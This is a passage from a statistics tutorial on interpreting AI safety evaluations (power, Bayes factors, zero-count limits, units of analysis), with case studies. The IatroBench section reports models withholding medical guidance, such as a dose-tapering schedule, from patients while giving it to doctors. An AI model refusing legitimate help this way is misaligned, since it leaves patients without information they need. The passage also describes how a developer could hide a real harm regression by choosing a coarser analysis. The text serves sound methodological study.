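Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, got a similarly uncertain result when they tested whether a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers. The refusal rate fell by 10 points in a test with 10 prompts, but the fall disappeared with 50 prompts and four answers to each. For another training method, they ran the 50-prompt test three times on the same stored models, and the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the second change was significant, with an interval from −19.6 to −3.4.

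Xu and colleagues reported that any change is smaller than about 11 points, but did not conclude that the training was either harmless or harmful. That figure matches their test's minimum detectable effect, which is not a proper upper limit, because a study with 80% power to detect an 11-point fall still misses a fall of that size one time in five.

The figure still seems about right. The three runs average −4.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.3 points if all the noise comes from the answers and 4 if it all comes from the prompts, so the lower end of the interval is between −9 and −12.

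### Why observed power adds nothing

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the effect they observed. If this "observed power" is high, they take the null result as good evidence that there is no effect. Hoenig and Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this is a mistake because, for a given test and threshold, observed power depends only on the p-value and so adds no information to it.

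When an estimate falls exactly on the significance threshold (p = 0.05), observed power is 50%, because if the true effect equalled that estimate, half of all repeated studies would produce a larger estimate and half a smaller one. Any null result has a smaller estimate relative to its standard error, so its observed power is below 50%. In the running example it is about 45%. With the normal distribution, a p-value of 0.20 always corresponds to observed power of 25%, and a p-value of 0.50 to 10%, however many queries the study had.

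Treating high observed power as support for "no effect" also ranks null results backwards. Observed power is highest for the null results with the lowest p-values, which are the ones with the most evidence of an effect.

The 23% power for a 5-point effect is different, because the evaluator chose the 5 points without looking at the result. It is useful for judging the design, but once the data are in, the interval is more informative because it also uses the observed difference and its actual variability.

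### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In the running example, the data are 4.5 times as probable if the true effect is 5 points as if it is zero (using the normal distribution). Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand would now have odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of the 5-point effect.

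Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can favour the null hypothesis. If the evaluator had observed a difference of exactly zero, the data would favour no effect over a 5-point effect by only about 2 to 1 with 24 queries, but by about 51 to 1 with 126 queries.

"The cue has some effect" is not a precise hypothesis, so the analyst has to specify which effects she considers plausible. If she uses a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the Bayes factor for an effect falls from 4.5 to 1.7. With a standard deviation of 20 points it is 1.0, because a result near 7.5 is less probable under a hypothesis that allows for very large effects. An analyst who reports a Bayes factor should therefore also report the distribution she chose and show how the Bayes factor changes with other reasonable ones.

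### When no answer is harmful

Suppose none of the 240 answers in one condition is harmful. The usual confidence interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though a model with a low harm rate can easily produce 240 harmless answers.

If the answers are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the probability of seeing no harmful answer among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

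(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Kaur credits its standard form to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose title asks "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For 240 answers the limit is 3/240, or about 1.2%. (It is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

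The 240 answers came from only 24 queries, however. If all ten answers to a query always agree, the evaluator has 24 independent observations, and the limit is about 12%. If the intra-cluster correlation is between 0 and 1, she can use a beta-binomial model. Kaur recommends this over putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials, because the design effect describes variances and is only a rough guide to the probability of a zero count.

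| Rate in question | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Average over these 24 queries | 1.2% |
| Average over queries of this kind, with a correlation of 0.375 | 3.3% |
| Average over queries of this kind, with a correlation of 1 | 12% |
| One particular query with ten harmless answers | 26% |

The 1.2% limit is valid for the fixed-set claim however much the 24 queries differ, as long as each answer comes from a fresh conversation. For a population claim, it is valid only if the queries all have the same harm rate. She can't use her data to choose between 1.2% and 12%, because scores that are all zero contain no information about how harmful answers cluster. She has to take the correlation from another study or report the 12% limit.

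To check their method for detecting improvements, Xu and colleagues applied it to 11 repeat evaluations of an untrained model, with 60 problems in each, and it found none. They give an upper limit on the false-detection rate of 24% if each evaluation counts once and 0.45% if each of the 660 tests does.

Zero harmful answers in both conditions is also weak evidence that the cue has no effect. With 24 queries in each condition, the cue could raise the average rate from zero to almost 12%. The evaluator would need 59 queries with no harmful answers to lower that limit to 5% without assuming anything about the correlation. She might do better to write harder queries, because a set that never draws a harmful answer can't show a reduction in harm either.

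### How often an unsafe model passes

An evaluator can also assume a harm rate and calculate how often a model with that rate would pass. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of producing no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
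|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The probability that a model which passed is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe models were before testing, so the 59.4% is not that probability.

At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. At 1 in 1,000, it takes about 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the eight contains. Similarly, finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts gives a Bayes factor of nearly 14 in favour of a rate of 0.5% over 1%, but only 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%.

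Kaur uses this to derive a boundary below which no affordable benchmark can certify that a model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model has harm rate p and an acceptable one has half that rate. A test of n prompts with no harmful outputs multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

To cut those odds in half, np/2 has to be at least ln 2, or 0.69, so n has to be at least 1.39/p. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 takes 9.2/p prompts, so the harm rate would have to be at least 9.2 in 100,000.

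The calculation assumes the prompts are approximately independent. Clustering by template makes a clean result more likely at the same average harm rate, which raises the boundary. A design effect of 1.9, as in the earlier example with ten variants per template, would put the first boundary at very roughly 2.6 in 100,000.

Other choices could lower it. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, and a stricter grader that also counts borderline outputs could raise a category's measured rate above the boundary. Kaur also accepts that adaptive testing might do better than the formula allows. The result is conditional, because nobody has good estimates of the true rates for the most dangerous categories, such as help with biological weapons.

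### A randomised trial with nine successes

Null results are also hard to interpret when the units are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no language models. The other, of 77, could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

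The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, all with harmless materials. The preregistered primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
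|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

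The risk ratio is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8% on the primary endpoint, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The interval for the difference excludes 21.6 points, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.15. The ratio suits rare and severe harms better, and on that scale the trial can't exclude a doubling. The paper's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is fair for the difference but too strong for the ratio.

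The trial was underpowered because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues used the success rate observed without language models to calculate 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. Hoenig and Heisey's criticism of observed power does not apply here, because the doubling and tripling do not come from the observed effect. The figures may be optimistic, since a rough calculation suggests that Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, had about 24% power for a doubling and 57% for a tripling.

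#### What the finer-grained model added

With only nine successes to compare, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to each participant's success or failure on each of the five tasks. The model gives each participant a separate skill level, so it does not treat five results from one person as results from five people. It also lets the effect of language model access vary by task. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is exploratory.

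For the three core tasks together, access multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and its priors.) For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that access helps at all is 85.5%.

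The added detail changed the best estimate from a slight disadvantage to a modest benefit. It also made a large negative effect on performance less plausible, because the lower end of the interval for the core tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.69. But the upper end, which matters most for safety, fell only from 2.62 to 2.35, so a doubling was still possible.

The estimate for a new task generalizes from the trial's five tasks. That is too few to measure how much the effect varies between tasks, so the interval depends heavily on the model's assumptions about that variation. An effect on one task could also spread to another, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and they chose how to divide their time. Hong and colleagues tried three other versions of the model and got similar overall estimates, but the estimates for individual tasks changed.

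The study also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the language-model group than in the other group. If the steps were independent coin flips, a split this uneven would have a p-value of about 0.00001, but they are far from independent, because the same people appear in every comparison and anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

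The paper's own analysis of the steps avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each participant reached on a task. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access helped people get further. That is reasonable evidence that access helped with the early stages, where people have to find a method and order the right materials, but much weaker evidence than the 21 out of 22 suggests.

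The result for cell culture is somewhat stronger. Participants with language models succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with language models and 62.5% without them (p = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out people who stopped attending, so the groups may no longer be alike. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

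Statistical analysis cannot extend the result to users or systems outside the trial. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### When an undecided result should count against deployment

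Kaur's decision rule uses L, the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. Under this rule, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.

Suppose the running example's numbers came from comparing a current model with a proposed update that may have raised the harmful share. Before the comparison, the company considers a 5-point rise and no rise equally likely, and it judges a wrongful release ten times as bad as a needless delay. It should then release the update only if, given the results, the odds of a 5-point rise are at most 1 to 10.

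| Study | Observed rise | Odds of a 5-point rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 queries | 7.5 points | 4.5 to 1 | Hold |
| 24 queries | 0 points | 1 to 2 | Hold |
| 126 queries | 0 points | 1 to 51 | Release |

An observed rise of zero in the small study would therefore not be enough to justify release, because the study provides too little evidence to outweigh the difference in harm between the two errors. If the errors were equally harmful, the same result would be enough.

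The prior odds matter as much as the costs. If experience suggested that only one update in 21 causes such a rise, a difference of zero in the small study would justify release, but the observed difference of 7.5 points still would not. A developer can get almost any answer by choosing the costs and prior odds after seeing the data, so the study plan should specify both.

There is also an argument from incentives. If a company can treat every undecided result as a pass, small studies are to its advantage, because they rarely find anything. If undecided results count against release, the company has a reason to pay for a study that can settle the question. In the earlier cost example, going from 24 queries to the 137 needed for the equivalence test would cost about $22,600, which is probably little compared with either error. (The company should plan the extension in advance or run a new study.)

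But delaying the update can also reduce safety. If the update fixes a known vulnerability, holding it back leaves users exposed, and L may be close to or even below 1. The company may also have options between release and delay, such as releasing to a small group of users or adding a filter until it has more data.

A rule that evaluators must always rule out a harm by testing would not work for the rarest and most severe harms. Below Kaur's boundary, even a perfectly safe model could not pass, because it would need more clean answers than evaluators could feasibly collect. For those harms, a developer needs other evidence, such as a red-teaming campaign that can distinguish unsafe models from safe ones.

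## What changing the unit after a null result does to the error rate

In the running example, the per-query test gave p = 0.08 and the fixed-query test of the same data gave p = 0.009. An evaluator hoping for a clear result may feel that the per-query test wasted her 480 answers by reducing them to 24 averages, and report the fixed-query test instead. If she still claims that the cue affects harmful requests of this kind in general, her risk of a false positive is well above 5%. The size of the risk depends on the study design and on how much the cue's effect varies between queries.

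### The false-positive rate when the standard error is too small

When the true average effect is zero and the standard error is correct, the estimate divided by its standard error (z) has a standard deviation of 1 and is above 1.96 or below -1.96 in 5% of studies.

Let r be the correct standard error for the claim divided by the one the test uses. If r is 2, every z is twice as large as it should be, so a z of 1.96 is less than one standard deviation from zero and chance will often produce it. In general, a z of 1.96 is 1.96/r standard deviations from zero, and

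false-positive rate = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/r))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The rate is 5% for r = 1, 33% for r = 2 and 51% for r = 3.

In the running example, the correct squared standard error for a population claim, multiplied by the number of queries (24), is 0.040. The fixed-query test uses 0.020, so r is √2, or 1.41, and the false-positive rate is 17%. The pooled test uses 0.032, so r is 1.12 and the false-positive rate is 8%.

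The error is much larger if the evaluator uses a different set of 24 queries in each condition. The baselines no longer cancel, so the correct figure becomes 2 × (0.06 + 0.01) = 0.14, while the pooled test still uses 0.032. The ratio is 4.375, the design effect from the first section. Its square root, r, is 2.09, which gives a false-positive rate of 35%.

If the same queries appear in both conditions and the cue affects all of them equally, the fixed-query test has the correct standard error and does not inflate the error rate.

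| Design | Finer test | r | False-positive rate | Per-query null results that become significant | False-positive rate with the threshold halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same queries, equal effect on each | Fixed-query | 1.00 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Same queries, varying effect | Pooled | 1.12 | 8% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Same queries, varying effect | Fixed-query | 1.41 | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| Different queries in each condition | Pooled | 2.09 | 35% | 31% | 28% |

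(All figures use the normal distribution and assume a true average effect of zero. The next two subsections explain the last two columns.)

r depends on the number of answers per query but not on the number of queries, so a study with 240 queries would have the same false-positive rates as one with 24. With 100 answers per query instead of 10, the false-positive rate would be 55% for the fixed-query test in paired studies and 75% for the pooled test in studies with different queries.

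The running example may understate the problem for unpaired studies. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found intra-cluster correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for code problems. At those correlations, the pooled test would have a false-positive rate between 44% and 53% with ten answers per query.

### Switching only after a null result

The rates above apply to an evaluator who uses the finer test from the start. They also apply to one who begins with the per-query test and switches only if it gives a null result. Both tests use the same estimate and differ only in the standard error, so any result that is significant with the larger standard error is also significant with the smaller one. Trying both is therefore the same as using the more lenient test alone. (In practice the two occasionally disagree the other way, because each estimates its standard error from the data.)

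Suppose 100 teams study cues that have no average effect, and each team uses its own set of 24 queries in both conditions. About 5 teams get a significant result from the per-query test. If the other 95 all switch to the fixed-query test, about 12 of them (12%) get a significant result. If the teams had instead used different queries in each condition and those 95 had switched to the pooled test, about 30 of them (31%) would have.

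In the paired design, the fixed-query test is significant at the 5% level whenever the per-query p-value is below 0.17, so reporting it is equivalent to reporting the per-query test at the 17% level without telling the reader. In the unpaired design, the pooled test is significant whenever the per-query p-value is below 0.35. A per-query p-value of 0.30, which few people would call suggestive, becomes 0.03 in the pooled test.

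A looser threshold detects more real effects. If the cue's true effect is 5 points, the switch raises the chance of a significant result in the paired design from 23% to 44%. But the additional findings are less reliable. If half of all cues had no average effect and the other half raised the harmful share by 5 points, about 10% of the increases that were significant in the per-query test would be false, compared with about 22% of those that became significant only after the switch (about 34% in the unpaired design).

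A result that becomes significant only after the analyst changes the unit is therefore still some evidence of an effect, but it is a mistake to present it as having passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

### Why halving the threshold does not repair it

The usual remedy for running two tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each test then has to reach p < 0.025. This gives each test a 2.5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%.

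Halving the threshold to 0.025 does not control the error rate when the fixed-query test is used for a population claim. The test's actual false-positive rate at that threshold is 11%, and the pooled test's rate in the unpaired design is 28%. Halving the threshold corrects for the number of tests, but these errors occur because the standard error leaves out part of the variation. The correction is enough for the pooled test in the paired design because the standard error there happens to be nearly right.

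Bringing the error rate down to 5% would require a threshold of p < 0.0056 for the fixed-query test and p < 0.00004 for the pooled test in the unpaired design. But the evaluator can calculate these thresholds only if she knows the correct standard error, and using them makes the finer tests give the same results as the per-query test. The running example's p-value of 0.009 would again be a null result.

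The fixed-query test checks only whether the cue has an average effect on these 24 queries. Even if the average effect over all such queries is zero, some evaluators will by chance write 24 queries on which the cue does raise harmful compliance. A significant fixed-query result would then be correct for those queries but would not hold for such queries in general, and adjusting the significance threshold cannot make it generalize.

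### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how choosing an analysis after seeing the data can produce a false result. It uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop and which observations to exclude. In one experiment, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The data were real and the test was legitimate, but the researchers had not disclosed the choices that led to the result.

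They also simulated 15,000 samples with no true effect. Each practice alone raised the false-positive rate above 5%: choosing between two correlated outcome measures and their average raised it to 9.5%, adding ten observations per condition after a null result to 7.7%, using a control variable flexibly to 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%.

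Simmons and colleagues did not include the choice of unit among the four choices they simulated. Switching to the fixed-query test in the running example raises the false-positive rate to 17%, more than any of the four does alone. Switching to the pooled test in the unpaired design raises it to 35%, more than the first three combined (30.9%). Most of the tests that Simmons and colleagues simulated would be valid if a researcher had planned just that one, and the error comes from picking the best of several. But a fixed-query test of a population claim has a false-positive rate of 17% even if the evaluator planned it in advance and ran nothing else. Preregistration, which means publicly committing to an analysis before collecting data, would prevent the switch but would not correct a wrong unit in the plan.

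An evaluator may also switch units without ever seeing two p-values. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish fishing, which is running many tests and reporting the best, from running a single test that would have been different if the data had been different. They think the second is common among honest researchers, who see only one dataset and to whom each choice seems to follow naturally from it. The p-value is misleading in both cases, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

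In the running example, the evaluator might look at a plot of the 24 differences before testing anything. The differences are widely scattered, so she decides that averages are too crude for such varied queries and analyses the individual answers instead. If the differences had been close together, she would have averaged them and found a significant effect. She runs only one test and has a sensible reason for choosing it, but her false-positive rate is above 5%. A population claim has to allow for the same scatter that made her avoid the averages.

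Gelman and Loken mention a related argument from other researchers. Someone with several reasonable measures may assume, perhaps correctly, that the one that gave a significant result is the least noisy, and then wrongly base the conclusion on that measure alone. The equivalent in an evaluation is to say that the per-observation test detected the effect because it is more sensitive. It is, but when the claim is about the population of queries, the test is also more sensitive to chance differences between sets of queries.

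Experiments on language models offer more of these choices than most experiments do. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that the cost of recruiting human participants discourages researchers from trying every variant, whereas another run of a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of settings, including model family, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

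Choosing the unit of analysis multiplies the number of analyses that these other choices allow. If an evaluator can also decide after seeing the results whether a refusal counts as missing data or as a safe answer, she has four possible analyses instead of two. It can be hard to separate the effect of the unit from the effect of such a decision, as a published medical evaluation shows.

### IatroBench

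*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The benchmark has 60 scenarios. In 54, the medically appropriate answer conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. The other six are controls in which caution is the right answer. In the main run, six models each answered every scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses. A separate earlier run covered 18 of the scenarios, with five responses per model. The main outcome is omission harm, scored from 0 (the answer gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (the model does not engage at all).

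Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, with each pair presenting the same case once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one pair, a patient taking a high dose of alprazolam has ten days of pills left, and their psychiatrist has retired. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded responses. It never gave the patient one, though it warned them about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription.

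The main comparison uses an appropriate unit, the pair. Gringras averaged the results within each pair and found that omission harm was 0.38 points higher for patients across five models (p = 0.003 over the 22 pairs). Gringras excluded the sixth model, GPT-5.2, from this comparison because it often returned blank answers.

#### An interaction with three p-values

A further analysis tested whether the doctor's version helps specifically with actions that conflict with safety training. Gringras had listed six to eight critical actions for every scenario and marked those likely to conflict, such as providing the schedule. For these actions, the models' success rate was 68.9% with patients and 82.0% with doctors, a difference of 13.1 points. For the other actions, it was 71.2% and 72.9%, a difference of 1.7 points. The interaction is the gap between the two differences, 11.4 points. This interaction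 is not among the paper's eight registered hypotheses.

| Unit of analysis | Number of units | p-value for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Single action grade | 2,484 | below 0.0001 |
| Scenario pair and model in combination | 40 | 0.0008 |
| Scenario pair | 8 | 0.07 |

The first test shuffles the grades, while the other two are one-sided Wilcoxon tests, so the type of test changes along with the unit. A two-sided test over the eight pairs would roughly double the p-value of 0.07.

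Single grades are too fine a unit even for a fixed-set claim. The 2,484 grades come from 398 responses, about six per response, so one outright refusal can miss several actions at once. Using the 40 combinations of model and scenario pair solves that problem, but five combinations share each pair. If the wording of one pair produces a large difference, it can do so in all five models.

The right p-value therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about medical scenarios of this kind in general, there are only eight independent units, and the interaction is not significant at the 5% level. If the claim is only about these eight pairs, the evidence is stronger. The interaction calculated from the published success rates is between 4 and 18 percentage points in all five models. If each model were equally likely to show a positive or a negative interaction, all five would be positive only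 one time in 32. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models, also graded the actions, and nobody graded them a second time.

Gringras gives the two less favourable p-values in the caption of the table that contains the result, and notes there that the first test treats every grade as independent. Readers can therefore see how the choice of unit changes the p-value, which few papers allow. The abstract reports the 13.1-point difference with its p-value over the 40 combinations but omits the p-value of 0.07.

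#### A test in which two things changed

The first registered hypothesis was that each model's typical omission harm exceeds 0.5. For GPT-5.2, the registered analysis of scenario averages gave p = 0.08, while the main analysis of individual responses gave p = 0.00003.

The change of unit may not fully explain this difference, because the registered analysis also leaves out blank answers. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 18 of the 125 responses analysed, and the main analysis gave each the worst score, 4. Without them, the model's average omission harm falls from 1.13 to 0.64, which is not far above the 0.5 it has to exceed.

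The paper's appendix lists a score for each of the 53 scenarios for which GPT-5.2 had a response, with the blanks counted as 4. Running the same kind of test on those scores separates the two changes:

| Unit of analysis | Blank answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Scored as 4 | 0.00003 |
| Scenario | Scored as 4 | about 0.0006 |
| Scenario | Left out | 0.08 |

Changing the unit made the p-value about twenty times as large but left the result clearly significant. Leaving out the blank replies raised it above 0.05. Leaving them out also reverses another of GPT-5.2's results. With the blanks included, the model appears to serve doctors 0.52 points worse than patients, because 17 of the 18 blanks were replies to doctors. Without them, it serves doctors 0.41 points better, and the other models also serve doctors better.

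Either treatment of the blanks is defensible. Someone who asks for urgent medical advice and gets an empty reply has received no help, so a score of 4 is fair from the user's point of view. But 85 of the 86 blanks in the main run used the full output allowance of 2,048 tokens, so the test settings, not caution in the model, may have caused them. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a rule in advance, as Gringras did, and to report the result under both treatments.

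Gringras discloses the departure from the registered plan in the text, in a footnote to the summary of results, and in an appendix that compares every planned test with the one run. The paper does not give the order in which the tests were run, so it shows that the result depends on the analysis, but not that the analysis was changed in response to a null result.

Another finding holds under any reasonable choice of unit because the effect is so large and consistent. Across 767 responses, the paper's more detailed grading procedure scored omission harm 0.91 points higher than a simpler AI judge did. Resampling combinations of scenario and model gives a 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.00, and resampling whole scenarios gives 0.80 to 1.03. The detailed procedure gave the higher score for 70% of the responses and the lower score for only one response.

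### When a switch is justified

Switching units after a null result can be justified if the first unit was wrong. Suppose a developer runs the same 24 requests on every new version of a model to catch regressions, and an analyst uses the per-query test out of habit. With the running example's variances, that test would have a false-positive rate of only 0.6% for a claim about those requests. It would detect a real 8-point rise on them about half the time, compared with 79% for the fixed-query test. Switching to the fixed-query test corrects the analyst's mistake, and refusing to switch because the first result is already known could leave a regression undetected.

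Changing the unit can also correct a test that was too strict for a population claim, such as the pooled test in a paired study with one answer per query. Switching to the per-query test would then be right, and would not raise the false-positive rate above 5%, because the per-query test is valid for that claim and the pooled test adds almost no false positives.

Both cases depend on whether the final test suits the claim. The defence fails if the evaluator changes the test without changing the claim.

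An argument for the new unit deserves some suspicion when it appears only after a null result, even if the argument is correct. If the per-query test had given p = 0.03, the evaluator would probably not have asked whether it was the right test. When researchers insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data had shown, Gelman and Loken ask why they did not register it beforehand. Readers can sometimes check the evaluator's original intent in the study's own documents. A protocol supports the switch if it describes the 24 requests as a fixed regression set, but not if it describes them as a sample of harmful requests.

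### The reverse switch

Most writers on researcher degrees of freedom assume that researchers want significant results. A company testing its own model may prefer a null result, and it can get one by switching to a coarser unit of analysis. In the regression test above, the fixed-query analysis of the running example's data gives p = 0.009. If the developer then averages within queries and reports p = 0.08, it hides a real signal by using an analysis that looks more careful than the first.

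Moving to still larger groups can make a real effect even harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator makes a population claim, the cue's true effect is 12 points, and the queries fall into four topics of six queries each. The per-query test has 80% power. If she averages within topics and runs a t-test on the four averages, the estimate has to be 3.18 standard errors from zero to reach significance, instead of 2.07, and power drops to about 50% even if the cue's effect doesn't vary by topic. With two groups of twelve queries, power would be about 18%. A sign-flip test on five or fewer groups cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

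The coarser unit may still be correct. If the cue has similar effects on queries about the same topic, ignoring this would make the standard error too small. But four topics provide almost no information about how similar these effects are, so a developer can make a plausible case for the coarser unit whether or not it is needed. The case is more convincing if the developer makes it before seeing a significant result.

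Reducing the answers to each query to a single verdict can hide a real difference. Suppose a cue raises the share of harmful answers on every query from 10% to 30%, and the developer labels a query harmful only if at least six of its ten answers are harmful. With the cue, a query would get that label less than 5% of the time, so nearly every query would pass in both conditions.

Statisticians would call each of these choices conservative because it lowers the chance of a false positive. But it may also make the test more likely to miss a real effect, which is a problem when that effect is a danger.

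### A disputed null result from 2024

A dispute over biological weapons raised the same issue, although it concerned the number of tests rather than the unit of analysis. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored each answer's accuracy out of 10 without knowing which group it came from.

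Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for each measure, task and group of participants, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each test had to reach p < 0.001, and with 25 people on each side, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.1 standard deviations. For a single uncorrected one-sided test, it would have been about 0.7.

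The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was inappropriate. He argued that it is meant for cases where a scientist tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, because an unnecessary correction had made a signal look weaker than it was. He thought the mistake was probably unintentional.

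Marcus is right that a single question fixed in advance needs no correction. A test of total accuracy also suits the data, because it gives each participant one score, just as a per-query analysis gives each query one average. But OpenAI's publication names no primary outcome chosen before the experiment. Although total accuracy is the natural choice, a critic who selects it after reading that it would be significant is also choosing an analysis with its result already known.

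Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the experts are the units and the task results aren't independent. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include more capable people, it would tend to do better on every task. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.35 for that difference.

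OpenAI interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find such information, and acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed to limit false positives, while a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg report that the model posed "at most" a slight risk, which omits some of these qualifications. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identified the correction as the main point of dispute and asked whether such experiments should be judged by more than statistical significance.

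OpenAI has since become more cautious about later models. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level of its safety framework for biological threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. These statements concern more capable systems, so they can't settle whether GPT-4 helped the experts in the 2024 experiment. Marcus proposed to settle that question with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

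## Reanalysing a null result without selective reporting

The evaluator in the running example has a null result from her per-query test (p = 0.08) and a significant one from the fixed-query test (p = 0.009). She can report both, but readers need to know which test she had planned, and that the significant result is evidence about her 24 queries only. A dated document is the easiest way to show what she had planned, so the procedure starts with writing one before the model gives its first answer.

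### Writing the plan

A plan for the running example fits in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cue changes the harmful share on requests of the kind our two specialists write |
| Unit of analysis | The query, averaged over 10 answers in each condition |
| Primary test | Two-sided paired t-test on the per-query differences, threshold 0.05 |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points |
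| Stopping rule | 24 queries, one analysis at the end |
| Refusals, blanks and grading | Refusals count as harmless; rerun a blank once, then drop it; named grading model with a fixed prompt |
| Fallback analysis | If the primary test is null, run the fixed-query test and report it as a claim about these 24 queries |

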